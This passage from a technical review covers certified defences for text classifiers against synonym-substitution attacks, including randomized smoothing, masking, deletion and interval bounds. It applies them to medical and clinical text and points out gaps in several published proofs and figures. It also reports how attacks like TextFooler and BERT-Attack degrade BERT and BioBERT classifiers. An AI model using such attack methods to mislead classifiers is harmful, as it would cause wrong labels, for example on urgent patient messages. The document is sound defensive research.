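For five replaceable words with an overlap of 0.98 each, q = 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096, and the leading label must be ahead by more than 0.19. With two labels, this requires a vote share of at least 60%, or 62% with the allowance for sampling. With 200 such words, q is 0.98 and the required lead is 1.96. No lead can be larger than 1, so certification is impossible even if the vote is unanimous. At this overlap, certification is possible for at most 34 replaceable words, even if the vote shares are known exactly.

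Ye and colleagues prove that the bound is the tightest possible using only the vote shares of the two leading labels. They do so by constructing base classifiers whose votes shift by the full amount the bound allows. Certifying the 200-word text therefore requires larger overlaps.

To achieve this, SAFER first links words through chains of synonyms into connected groups. If a group has fewer than K members (100 by default), the whole group becomes the sampling set of every word in it. The overlap between any two members is then exactly 1, so replacing one with the other leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. Only words in larger groups, which draw from their 100 nearest neighbours within the group, reduce the product. A 200-word review made up of words from small groups has q = 0, so any lead beyond the sampling allowance certifies it.

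However, the smoothed classifier cannot distinguish the members of a small group, because they produce the same copies. Giving linked synonyms one shared vector, which failed for the large group containing "good" and "bad", has the same effect. If a chain of loose synonyms linked "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure) in a small group, swapping one word for the other would never change a message's vote shares.

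The choice of K balances these effects. Ye and colleagues measured it with a convolutional network on film reviews:

| K | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With small sampling sets, the classifier is accurate, but the top label's lead is often too small for a certificate. With very large sets, nearly every correct label has a certificate, but fewer labels are correct because random replacement has destroyed much of the text's meaning.

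The 81.2% certified accuracy on 1,250 film reviews was slightly above the 79.7% that the interval method of Jia and colleagues reached in the same comparison. The 74.2% reported in the interval method's original paper relates to a different synonym table. A network that processes individual characters reached 82.0%, and BERT reached 87.4%. For BERT, Ye and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only the top layer on random copies. On 6,500 Amazon reviews with five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the interval method. Keeping a clear lead for one label is probably much harder with five labels than with the two used for film reviews.

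### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing whether any one person is in it. It adds randomness so that the probability of any result changes by at most a factor e^ε when one record changes. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) treats a text as the database and each word as a record. Its method, WordDP, certifies a text against up to L substitutions.

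WordDP averages the base classifier's scores over random copies. If the copies satisfy the privacy condition, an allowed substitution can at worst divide the top label's average score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by e^ε. The certificate therefore requires

top score > e^(2ε) × second score.

With two labels, the top score must exceed 0.73 when ε = 0.5 and 0.95 when ε = 1.5. On film reviews, almost no text met this condition when ε was about 1.5.

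Under the privacy condition, copies that leave the base classifier's scores nearly unchanged must appear more often. Computing the copies' exact probabilities would mean running f on every allowed text. WordDP instead draws copies uniformly and weights each one, which takes one run of f per copy and one for the original.

The proof has a gap when L is smaller than the number of replaceable words. It assumes that the original and attacked texts have the same set of possible copies, which is true when every replaceable word may change but not in general. With L = 1, "severe dyspnoea" can become "serious dyspnoea" or "severe breathlessness", but not "serious breathlessness". If an attacker has already changed the text to "serious dyspnoea", one substitution can produce "serious breathlessness". That copy has zero probability under the original text and positive probability under the attacked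 one, so no factor e^ε can bound the ratio between them.

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP with an LSTM on film reviews and on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. They plot certified accuracy as curves for different values of ε and L. They also attacked texts that had a certificate and measured the share of altered versions that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly. If the certificates were sound and covered the attack, this share would be almost equal to the accuracy on unaltered text, which was close to 100%. WordDP's best result was 97.2% on film reviews but only 71.9% on news. SAFER scored 72.7% and 64.7%. The attack took its synonyms from WordNet and also swapped names for similar names, so many of the harmful replacements were probably not in the synonym table. The gap in the proof could also have contributed to WordDP's errors.

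### Noise over ranked synonyms

SAFER draws every member of a sampling set with equal probability, although some are much closer in meaning to the original word than others. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, rank each word's synonyms by similarity and draw closer ones more often. The probability falls in steps down the ranking, by a factor of e^(−λ) per step. They set λ = 5/s, where s is the number of available synonyms (50, 100 or 250 in their experiments).

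The certificate limits the sum of the ranks of all replacements, known as an l1 distance. Keeping a word counts 0, its closest synonym counts 1, the next counts 2, and so on. If p is a lower limit on the top label's vote share and p′ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the certified radius is the larger of

ln(p/p′) / (2λ) and −ln(1 − p + p′) / λ.

With s = 250, p = 0.95 and p′ = 0.05, the two values are 74 and 115, so the radius is 115. An attacker could replace 23 words with their fifth-ranked synonyms, or one word with its 115th, without changing the prediction. With s = 50, the same vote gives a radius of 23.

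This formula treats a replacement as a move along one numbered list, but each word has its own ranking of synonyms. "Excellent" may be the closest synonym of "good" while "good" is only the third-closest synonym of "excellent". After "excellent" replaces "good", the program ranks the synonyms of "excellent" instead, so the copies need not follow the shifted staircase that the formula assumes. The radius therefore seems to hold strictly only for words whose rankings are consistent with a single list.

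Zhang and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on 500 texts from each of three collections. For each text, they used 100 noisy copies to pick the most common predicted label and 100,000 to estimate that label's share of the predictions, at 99.9% confidence. The table shows the best certified accuracy against synonym substitution across three noise levels.

| Data and base classifier | Text-CRS | SAFER |
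|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 92.8% | 92.0% |
| Amazon reviews, LSTM | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Amazon reviews, BERT | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.0% | 77.8% |
| IMDB, BERT | 89.6% | 86.4% |

SAFER reached 90.2% on the Amazon task here, compared with 24.9% earlier, because this version had two labels instead of five. These percentages are also reported without a minimum radius, and certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows.

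The paper claims higher accuracy than earlier methods in every setting, but its results include exceptions. At the lowest noise level, SAFER scored 82.8% on Amazon reviews with the LSTM, compared with 82.6% for the paper's method. At the highest noise level, CISS, which combines interval bounds with smoothing, scored 84.0% on film reviews with BERT, compared with 78.8%.

The headline improvement of 64% also needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues averaged certified accuracy over five attacks, four of which reorder, insert or delete words. They counted SAFER as 0% on those four because it does not certify against them. On the one attack that substitutes synonyms, average certified accuracy was 88.0% for Text-CRS and 86.5% for SAFER.

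### Hiding the changed words

Unlike the methods so far, RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, doesn't need a synonym table specifying which replacements an attacker may use. In each copy of the text, it replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a mask symbol. BERT was originally trained to predict masked words, so it can often predict a text's topic from the few words left.

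Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker changes d words. If all d changed words happen to lie behind masks, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. It makes no difference whether the attacker wrote a synonym, an antonym or a string of random letters, and this is why the method needs no table. The chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

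Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Only copies with a visible changed word can alter the vote. Let p be the vote share of the leading label and let β be that label's share among those copies of the original text. In the worst case the label loses all of these votes, so its share after the attack is at least p − βΔ. If this is above one half, the label cannot change.

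For a 40-word news item with four words visible and five changed, Δ is 0.43. Δ rises to 0.98 when half the words are visible, because twenty masks rarely cover all five changed words. A useful certificate therefore requires very heavy masking.

The required vote share also depends on β. Setting β = 1 is always safe, and in the example with four visible words it requires a vote share above 0.93. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p, which lowers the threshold to 0.87, because they found the two almost equal for randomly chosen positions. But an attacker does not choose positions at random, and copies vote for the label most often when the words that matter most to it are visible.

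Setting β = p can certify a message whose label an attacker can change by replacing one word. Suppose a ten-word message to a clinic contains the word "severe", and each copy shows three of the ten words. There are 120 possible copies, and 36 of them show "severe". Suppose the base classifier labels all 36 urgent, along with 55 of the other 84. The vote share is 91/120, or 0.76, and Δ for one changed word is 0.3. With β = p the test gives 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.53, so it certifies the message. But the true β for "severe" is 1. If an attacker replaces that word and the 36 copies switch to "routine", only 55 of the 120 copies still vote for "urgent" and the label changes. The stated 95% confidence covers sampling error but not the error from this approximation. The choice of β makes little difference when votes are close to unanimous, so many of the published certificates may still be valid.

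Zeng and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 1,000 texts from each of two collections. They used 1,000 masked copies of each text to find the label and 5,000 to certify it. On AG News with 90% of the words masked, at least half of the texts were certified against changes to any five words, and accuracy on unaltered text was 91.1%. With 40% masked, accuracy was 96.2%, but the median certificate covered one changed word.

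Masking worked less well on SST2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. Certifying half the sentences against changes to two words required masking at least 70% of the words, which lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. At 90% masking, the classifier failed to learn the task. A news article usually contains many words that indicate its topic, but the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word such as "love". Clinical and legal labels that depend on one term would probably be hard to certify for the same reason.

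The attack results in the same paper show why a voting classifier shouldn't be judged by its accuracy under attack. With only 5% of the words masked, RanMASK could certify almost no changes, yet it kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the raw scores of the copies instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 13.2%. The same switch lowered SAFER's accuracy from 78.6% to 26.1%. TextFooler tries changes one word at a time and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence. If nearly all copies vote the same way, a single change has no visible effect on the count, so TextFooler has no basis for choosing which changes to keep. An attack that changed several words at once might do better.

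### Deleting words instead of masking them

A mask keeps a word's place in the text, so RanMASK offers no certificate when an attacker adds or removes a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes words from the copies, leaving no gaps. If an attacker inserts a word and a copy deletes it, no trace of it remains. The certificate therefore covers substitutions, insertions and deletions together, measured by edit distance, the smallest number of such changes that turns one text into the other.

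Each copy deletes every word independently with the same probability t. The chance that all r substituted words disappear is tʳ, so a vote share can move by at most 1 − tʳ and the lead must be at least 2(1 − tʳ). This is SAFER's condition with t in place of the overlap. Solving for r gives the certified radius

r = log(1 − lead/2) / log t, rounded down.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of deletions, insertions and substitutions. With a deletion rate of 90% and a lead of 0.98, the radius is six edits. Six is also the maximum at that rate, reached when the vote is unanimous. The maximum is three edits at a rate of 80% and thirteen at 95%.

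Certificates based on edit distance can cover synonyms with different numbers of words, which certificates for fixed-length texts cannot. Replacing "dyspnoea" with "shortness of breath" takes three edits, one substitution and two insertions. With t = 0.9, a lead of 0.55 is enough to certify the replacement, and nobody has to list the phrase in advance.

A certificate that doesn't rely on a synonym table also covers edits that change the meaning. For example, one substitution turns "severe dyspnoea" into "no dyspnoea". If RanMASK or CERT-ED certifies either message against even one substitution, the classifier gives both messages the same label, so at least one label is wrong if only the first message is urgent. Wherever one word decides the correct label, the classifier therefore loses either some accuracy or some certificates. A synonym table avoids this conflict as long as its entries preserve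 the label.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested RoBERTa on five collections. They used 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the certificate, at 95% confidence. They report the median certified radius over the whole test set.

| Data | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 edits |
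| IMDB | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 edits |
| Spam emails | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 edits |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 edits |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 edits |

For spam and for LUN, the median text reached the largest radius possible at that deletion rate. These emails and articles contain so many clues that a tenth of the words is usually enough to classify them. Film reviews lost the most accuracy, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more in reviews.

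Text-CRS also claims to cover insertions and deletions. It adds random noise to the word vectors for insertions, blanks out random words for deletions, and shuffles word positions in both cases. According to Huang, Marchant and colleagues, these certificates have a radius of zero edits for any text longer than two words. They developed a competing method, but their objection is mathematical, so others can check it.

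### The price in accuracy and computation

Random changes remove information, so smoothing usually lowers accuracy on unaltered text. The loss was small for spam and news topics and larger for sentiment. CERT-ED, for example, lost 0.2 points on spam and 5.2 on film reviews. All five methods limit the loss by training on altered copies of the text, so an organisation that wants to certify an existing classifier should expect to retrain at least part of it.

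The other cost is the number of times the base classifier has to run.

| Method | Runs per certified text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 5,000 | 99% |
| Text-CRS | 100,100 | 99.9% |
| RanMASK | 6,000 | 95% |
| CERT-ED | 5,000 | 95% |

Certifying the 500 test texts of one Text-CRS experiment therefore took about 50 million runs. A smaller sample gives a smaller radius because it leaves more doubt about the share of votes for other labels. With s = 50, the radius formula gives 89 for 100,000 unanimous votes and 59 for 5,000.

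Wang and colleagues found that SAFER took 230 seconds per film review and 97 seconds per news item, while WordDP took 6 and 3 seconds. At 230 seconds each, 1,000 reviews would take SAFER 64 hours, whereas Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in five seconds with interval bounds on a small network. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to computing the overlaps between sampling sets. But the overlaps depend only on the synonym table, so a program could compute them once for the whole vocabulary and reuse them for every text. CERT-ED ran about three times as fast as RanMASK, and its copies are much shorter because it deletes words instead of replacing them with mask symbols.

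Labelling a text without certifying it takes fewer runs. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies for this, and 100 when they tested attacks. Even with 100 copies, classifying each message to a clinic would take a hundred times as much computation. A hospital could certify a sample of past messages to assess the classifier and use votes over fewer copies in daily work, but most new messages would then have no certificate.

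### Language models with billions of parameters

The proofs do not depend on the size of the base classifier, so smoothing applies in principle to a language model instructed to choose a label for a text. The certified results above, published between 2020 and 2024, come from much smaller models. BERT in its standard size has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with seven billion parameters needs roughly 64 times as much computation for each word it processes. If each copy of a text has 300 word fragments, a certificate based on 5,000 copies would require the model to process 1.5 million fragments.

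The classifier must also label the altered copies accurately. RoBERTa could label news with 90% of the words masked because Zeng and colleagues had trained it on such texts. Training a much larger model this way takes a lot of computation, and a customer who can only send queries to the model may be unable to do it. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) avoids the extra training by having the language model fill in the masked words before it labels the text. The proof still holds because the filling-in step counts as part of the base classifier. If the masks cover all the changed words, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. However, filling in the words requires another run of the model for every copy, and the model may choose words that point to the wrong label.

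A certificate for a hosted model also holds only for the base classifier it was computed on. If the provider updates the model or the user rewrites the instruction, that classifier changes, and the program has to repeat the vote for every text.

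## What has been certified on medical, legal or technical text?

Very little has been certified on medical, legal or technical text, and apparently nothing against synonym substitution. In a 2024 study, revised in January 2025, Casadio and colleagues compared sixteen earlier methods for verifying text classifiers. Those methods used eleven datasets, mostly reviews of films, products and businesses, along with news, general questions and pairs of everyday sentences. Casadio and colleagues class only one, a collection of toxic online comments, as safety-critical. Cert-RNN, a 2021 method, used these comments, but it certified small networks against any shift of the word vectors up to a fixed distance and had no synonym table.

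A brief search for later work found no synonym certificate for clinical, legal, financial, security or scientific text, but the search was too small to show that none exists. The newest synonym method found was S-GBT, from June 2026, for which Bouri and colleagues report headline results on film reviews and Yahoo! questions. The closest data to security text are the spam emails that Huang, Marchant and colleagues used for CERT-ED, but that certificate is measured in edits of any kind, not specifically synonym substitutions. The main evidence for medical text is an experiment by Casadio and colleagues.

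### Proofs for medical queries

Casadio and colleagues wanted a filter that recognises medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Of the 2,917 risk-graded Reddit queries mentioned earlier, 1,417 are medical. Serious and critical cases were so scarce that they merged all the grades into one class. The proofs therefore concern whether a query is medical, not how urgent it is.

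The classifier has two parts, and the proofs cover only the second. The first, Sentence-BERT, is a pretrained encoder with 22 million parameters that turns the whole query into one vector. The second is a small network that takes a 30-number version of this vector, passes it through 128 units and outputs a score for each of the two classes. These layer sizes give the small network about 4,200 parameters, although the paper lists its size as 10⁴.

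To build a region, a program rewords a training query several times and encodes each version. It rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the training sentences vary most, then draws the smallest box containing all the versions. The box works as it does in interval bound propagation (IBP), except that a point in it represents a whole sentence instead of a word. If a verifier proves that the network labels the entire box "medical", every sentence whose vector lies in the box gets that label.

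The rewordings contain typing errors or word-level changes such as deletions and repetitions, or are complete rephrasings by a language model. Casadio and colleagues left out synonym replacement as a word-level change because they expected the rephrasings to cover it. They also describe leaving out negation for medical queries, since it can turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". The experiment shows how verification behaves on medical text, but it does not certify robustness to synonym substitution, because a sentence containing a synonym that none of the rephrasings used may fall outside the box.

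### Verifiability and generalisability

Casadio and colleagues measure two properties of a set of regions:

verifiability = regions proved to have one label / all regions

generalisability = reworded sentences that land in a region / all reworded sentences

The table compares four ways of drawing regions around the 989 medical queries in the training set. The network was trained in the ordinary way and verified with ERAN, an incomplete method that bounds each unit by linear functions.

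| Regions | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|
| One box around all queries, shrunk to exclude non-medical ones | 0% | 37.13% |
| A cube of half-width 0.05 around each query | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| A cube of half-width 0.005 around each query | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| A box around rewordings of each query | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes score very well on verifiability but have almost no practical value, because only 10 of 11,209 reworded queries landed in any of them. The single large box contained over a third of the reworded queries, but ERAN could not prove anything about it.

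Boxes around rewordings worked better than cubes because they extend mainly in directions in which real sentences vary. ERAN proved ten times as many boxes as wider cubes. Generalisability rose by only a quarter of a percentage point, even though the average box had about 200 times the volume of a cube. The rewordings came from Polyjuice, a language model designed to write altered versions of a sentence, which need not keep the original meaning.

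### Training and the choice of verifier

Casadio and colleagues then trained the network on the hardest points they could find in each box. The training program starts from a point inside the box, follows the slope of the loss towards a misclassification without leaving the box, and trains the network to give the correct label to the point it reaches. Test accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.5%, but the share of boxes proved by Marabou, a complete verifier, rose from 61.6% to 82.2%. Adding the rewordings to the training data as ordinary examples instead lowered the share from 61.6% to 38.2%.

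The choice of verifier made an even larger difference. All five results below are for the same trained network and the same rewordings.

| Verifier | Shape of region | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | Box | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73% |
| CORA | Box | 29.10% |

In one passage, the paper claims that Marabou proves more regions than αβ-CROWN, but these results show the reverse. Given enough time, a complete verifier proves every region that has a single label, so no sound method could prove more. Marabou probably ran out of time on some boxes. For CORA, replacing boxes with zonotopes nearly doubled the share of regions it proved, a large gain for a network with only two layers.

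Most rewordings have no proof, even at 88% verifiability. The generalisability of 28.74% was measured over all 989 boxes, whether or not a verifier proved them, so at most 29% of the reworded queries landed in a proved region.

### Were the sentences unseen?

Casadio and colleagues reported much better coverage in a second experiment, where they replaced Polyjuice with Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and mixed its rephrasings with typing errors and word-level changes. They also discarded rewordings whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. Marabou proved 73.5% of the boxes, and 10,964 of 15,530 reworded queries, or 70.6%, fell inside proved boxes.

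However, these were probably the same sentences the program had used to draw the boxes. The paper's notation is the same for both sets, and 15,530 is exactly the number of rewordings generated from the 989 training queries. A box always contains the sentences it was drawn around, so proving 73.5% of the boxes covers about 73.5% of those sentences. The reported count fits this explanation, since the filter kept 14,943 rewordings and 73.47% of that is 10,979, only 15 more than reported.

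If this is right, the 70.6% is no evidence about new rewordings, and running the classifier on the sentences it counts would have been enough to check them. A fair test would draw the boxes around one set of rewordings and measure coverage on another set, preferably one written by patients.

### Embedding error and faulty rewordings

A proved region can also contain sentences that belong in the other class. The encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together, or the program may have drawn the box around a faulty rewording. Casadio and colleagues measure this with a third quantity:

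embedding error = regions containing a sentence of another class / all regions

The embedding error was zero for the medical queries, because none of 12,709 reworded non-medical queries landed in a proved medical region. In a parallel experiment on questions such as "Are you a robot?", the embedding error was at most 0.09% (3 of 3,400 regions).

This is reassuring for a filter that separates medical questions from everything else. Separating urgent from routine messages would be harder, because messages in the two classes can differ by a single word. The embedding error could be much higher for that task, but the experiment didn't measure it.

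Two annotators also checked whether rewording had changed the meaning. For 50 medical queries rephrased by Vicuna, one annotator was sure the label still applied in 88% of cases and the other in 74%. Most of the remaining ratings were "unsure", and across both datasets the annotators agreed only weakly on this question. Vicuna sometimes rendered an idiom literally, turning "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period". It also sometimes added a cause the patient had not mentioned, such as low blood sugar for a headache. Casadio and colleagues note that such additions would do more harm if the labels included the level of risk.

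### Detecting attacks on clinical data

*Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022) covers both clinical data and certificates but does not certify clinical text. Its RADAR method learns to compress and reconstruct genuine health records. Records altered by attackers should be harder to reconstruct, so RADAR flags those with a large reconstruction error. It also checks whether the classifier treats the original and the reconstruction differently, and how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. Another method, MATCH, compares predictions made from a text with those made from accompanying numerical measurements, and flags disagreement.

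The dissertation's only text certificates come from WordDP and cover film reviews and news. Another chapter certifies time-series classifiers, including those for heart recordings, against changes in the signal. Its distance measure suits curves and does not apply directly to word substitution.

Detection solves a different problem from certification. A detector can stop an attacker's altered text, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier labels the text correctly, and new attacks may evade it. Synonyms also occur in ordinary messages, as when a patient writes "breathlessness" instead of "dyspnoea". The hospital needs the right label for that message, and a detector that flagged it would only send it to a member of staff.

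### Attacks on a classifier of medical notes

Where there are no proofs, attacks at least give an upper limit on robustness. *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on medical text. The model assigned 3,140 patient notes to 18 specialties, and each attack could change at most a tenth of the words.

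The proposed defence generates altered notes that lower the classifier's confidence without changing its label, and adds them to the training data. It also adjusts the final scores according to how often each noun appears in each specialty, since "stomach" is common in gastroenterology and rare in podiatry.

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 87.7% |
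| TextFooler | 20.1% | 65.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 37.4% | 59.6% |
| TextBugger | 40.6% | 66.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 17.2% | 40.9% |

Medical pretraining did not make BioBERT robust. BERT-Attack and TextFooler, which replace whole words, did more damage than DeepWordBug, which introduces spelling errors. Even with the defence, BERT-Attack made the model mislabel more than half of the notes it had labelled correctly.

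The synonym sets for the training data came from WordNet, which covers general English. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried sets of 5 to 50 words and found that accuracy showed no clear gain above 20 and declined slightly from about 40. These results can guide the choice of set size for training, but they don't show which replacements are medically correct. The paper reports no check by clinicians that the attacked notes still belonged to the same specialty, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

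The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes three runs on 200 notes each, but a table note mentions 1,000 test examples. With the stated five-way split, the test set would contain only 628 notes.

Tests on another specialised task suggest that mild rewording does less harm. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, differently trained classifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy when synonyms replaced 30% of the eligible terms, but their losses differed more at 50% and above. Unlike TextFooler's replacements, these were not chosen to cause errors.

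### Long notes

How the certification methods would perform on a classifier like BioBERT has to be inferred from their mathematics and their results on general text. The first difficulty is length, because discharge summaries can run to thousands of words. The notes in the specialty study most often had 180 to 230 words, similar to many film reviews, so IBP could probably handle them with a small convolutional network.

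SAFER, the smoothing method by Ye and colleagues, may fail to certify long documents even when the vote is unanimous, as in the earlier example of a text with 200 replaceable words. With sampling sets of 100 words, two different sets overlap by at most 0.99, so SAFER can certify a document only if at most 68 of its replaceable words have sampling sets that differ from those of a synonym. A 2,000-word summary would exceed this limit if 4% of its words were of this kind. Capping the number of substitutions would remove the problem but weaken the guarantee.

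Masking and deletion have no such limit on length. But if they hide 90% of the words, a decisive remark that appears only once, such as a mention of an allergy, is missing from nine in ten copies.

### Several labels per document

The certificates described so far assume one label per text, but hospitals often assign several diagnosis codes to one record, and a legal document can concern several subjects. Casadio and colleagues restrict their experiments to two classes.

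Extending IBP to multi-label classifiers is simple in principle. If the classifier assigns every label whose score exceeds a threshold, the verifier only has to check that no score interval contains its threshold. Certifying the complete set of labels is harder than certifying one label, because the certificate fails if any label is uncertain. Suppose a classifier has 50 possible codes, and the verifier succeeds for each code on 99% of records. If failures were independent, it would certify the full set of codes for only about 61% of records.

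With smoothing, the same random copies can be used for all 50 votes, so the number of classifier runs stays the same. But the program needs stricter statistics to keep the total risk of a false certificate at 1%. With 5,000 copies, Hoeffding's inequality requires an allowance of 0.021 on the vote share of a single label. Dividing the 1% risk among 50 labels raises the allowance slightly, to 0.029.

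Another option is to certify a ranked list. *AdaptDel* (2025), a smoothing method that varies the share of text it deletes, cites an earlier certificate for "top-k" predictions. Such a certificate shows that a label stays among the k highest-ranked. That could suit a program that suggests ten codes to a human coder, but a program that files codes automatically needs the exact set certified.

### Rare classes

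Certified accuracy is an average over all test texts, so it can hide a complete failure on a rare class. If 2% of messages are critical and a classifier labels every message "not critical", its certified accuracy is 98%. A hospital would need the certified accuracy for each class.

Both medical studies avoided the rarest classes. Casadio and colleagues merged the serious and critical queries with the rest, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues removed specialties with fewer than 30 notes. Even a specialty with exactly 30 notes would have about six in the test set. Certifying all six would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method can certify at least 61% of such notes.

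Casadio and colleagues drew regions around one class, an approach that can concentrate the proofs where a missed case is most dangerous. A hospital, for example, could collect critical messages and draw a region around rewordings of each. Inside a proved region the classifier cannot miss a critical message, although it may still raise false alarms. The hospital would need enough real examples to cover the ways patients describe emergencies.

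### Words split into fragments

BioBERT and similar models split uncommon words into fragments. "Dyspnoea" might become four fragments while "breathlessness" becomes three, so replacing one with the other shifts every later fragment by one position. The IBP methods use one box per word position and cannot represent this shift directly. A long replacement can also push the end of a note beyond the model's input window, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set at 512 fragments.

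SAFER avoids this difficulty because it replaces words before the model splits them, so the splitting and any truncation count as part of the base classifier. Text-CRS, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues, ranks replacements word by word and avoids the difficulty only if the model receives one vector per word.

CERT-ED deletes word fragments, so its radius counts fragments, not words. If "dyspnoea" has four fragments and its replacement has three, the change takes four edits. At a deletion rate of 90%, certifying that change requires a lead of 0.69 in the vote. Two such replacements take eight edits, more than the six that can be certified at that rate. Medical and chemical names often have many fragments, so a radius of six may cover six everyday words but only one or two technical terms.

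### Pretrained encoders

The strongest classifiers of specialised text rely on large pretrained models, which are also the hardest to bound. According to Casadio and colleagues, αβ-CROWN can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, too few for BERT. They also report that IBP bounds are usually too loose to be useful in networks with more than about ten layers, and BioBERT has twelve.

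Their solution is to verify a small network on top of the encoder and place it in front of a chatbot as a filter. Queries that the filter recognises as medical go to a tightly controlled, rule-based system. To justify a dedicated filter, they report that Vicuna, when only instructed to refuse medical questions, had an F1 score of 64%, compared with about 95% for the best trained classifiers. The F1 score combines missed queries and false alarms. Vicuna dates from 2023, and errors in the interface removed about 40% of its answers, so this comparison is a poor guide to current language models.

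The filter leaves the encoder unverified, and a better encoder doesn't necessarily help. After robust training, Marabou verified 73.5% of the medical regions with a 22-million-parameter encoder, but only 20.2% and 24.9% with encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The two larger encoders spread the rewordings of a query over much larger boxes.

Such proofs would certify robustness to synonym substitution only if every allowed substitution were shown to produce a vector inside a box covered by a proof. For a short query with few synonyms, a program could encode every variant and check this, but it could also run the small network on each vector, which would make the proof about the box unnecessary. Longer texts have too many variants to encode, so certifying them would again require bounds on the encoder.

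Smoothing is therefore the more realistic choice for an existing BioBERT classifier. Certifying the 628 test notes in the specialty study with 5,000 altered copies of each would take about 3.1 million classifier runs. For large language models, *CluCERT* makes the copies by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones.

It is not yet known how many clinical labels a classifier would still get right after the random changes. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), a classifier of combined text and images had 100% accuracy without smoothing, 75.7% when random replacement affected a tenth of the text, and 32.4% when it affected a quarter. The replacements were arbitrary words, which reduce accuracy more than synonyms do. When the random changes affected only words added at the end, accuracy was still 94.9% at the higher rate.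 A clinical classifier's accuracy would probably be between these results, depending on how well the synonym table preserves the terms that determine the label.

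## What happens to the guarantee when the synonym table lacks the domain's terms?

When a synonym table lacks a field's terms, the guarantee covers fewer substitutions, so the classifier's certified accuracy will usually be higher than with a complete table. Gaps in a general synonym table can therefore make a classifier look more robust on medical text than it is.

For a fixed classifier f, the proof is short. Take two synonym tables, A and B, and suppose that for every word w the synonym set S_A(w) lies inside S_B(w). Then for any text of n words,

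S_A(x₁) × … × S_A(xₙ) ⊆ S_B(x₁) × … × S_B(xₙ).

If f gives every text in the larger product the same label, it also gives that label to every text in the smaller one, so any input that is robust under B is robust under A.

True robust accuracy, the share of inputs that f labels correctly under every allowed substitution, therefore cannot fall when a developer removes entries from the table. With an empty table, the only allowed text is the original, so robust accuracy equals accuracy on unaltered text. A cap on the number of substitutions doesn't affect the argument.

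### The clinic example with a missing entry

The linear clinic classifier could not get a certificate for "severe dyspnoea", because the allowed text "grave breathlessness" scored −0.3. If the developer deletes the entry for "dyspnoea" from the synonym table, the lowest-scoring text still allowed is "grave dyspnoea", which scores 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.9, so the message gets a certificate. The classifier has not changed, and it still labels a patient's message "not urgent" if the patient writes "grave breathlessness".

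Certified accuracies are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same synonym table. The interval method of Jia and colleagues reached 74.2% and 79.7% on film reviews, but with different tables. For the 79.7%, Ye and colleagues used a table that counts two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) is at least 0.8. The two percentages alone don't show whether the network that scored 79.7% was more robust or had fewer substitutions to withstand.

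A missing entry also affects training. In interval bound propagation (IBP), a word without alternatives has a box of zero width, so relying on it adds nothing to the worst-case loss. Training for certified accuracy therefore favours networks that rely on such words. If the table lists "breathlessness" under "dyspnoea", training pushes the network towards similar outputs for the two words, but without that entry the network can give "dyspnoea" a large weight and "breathlessness" none.

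### Which methods respect the order of the tables?

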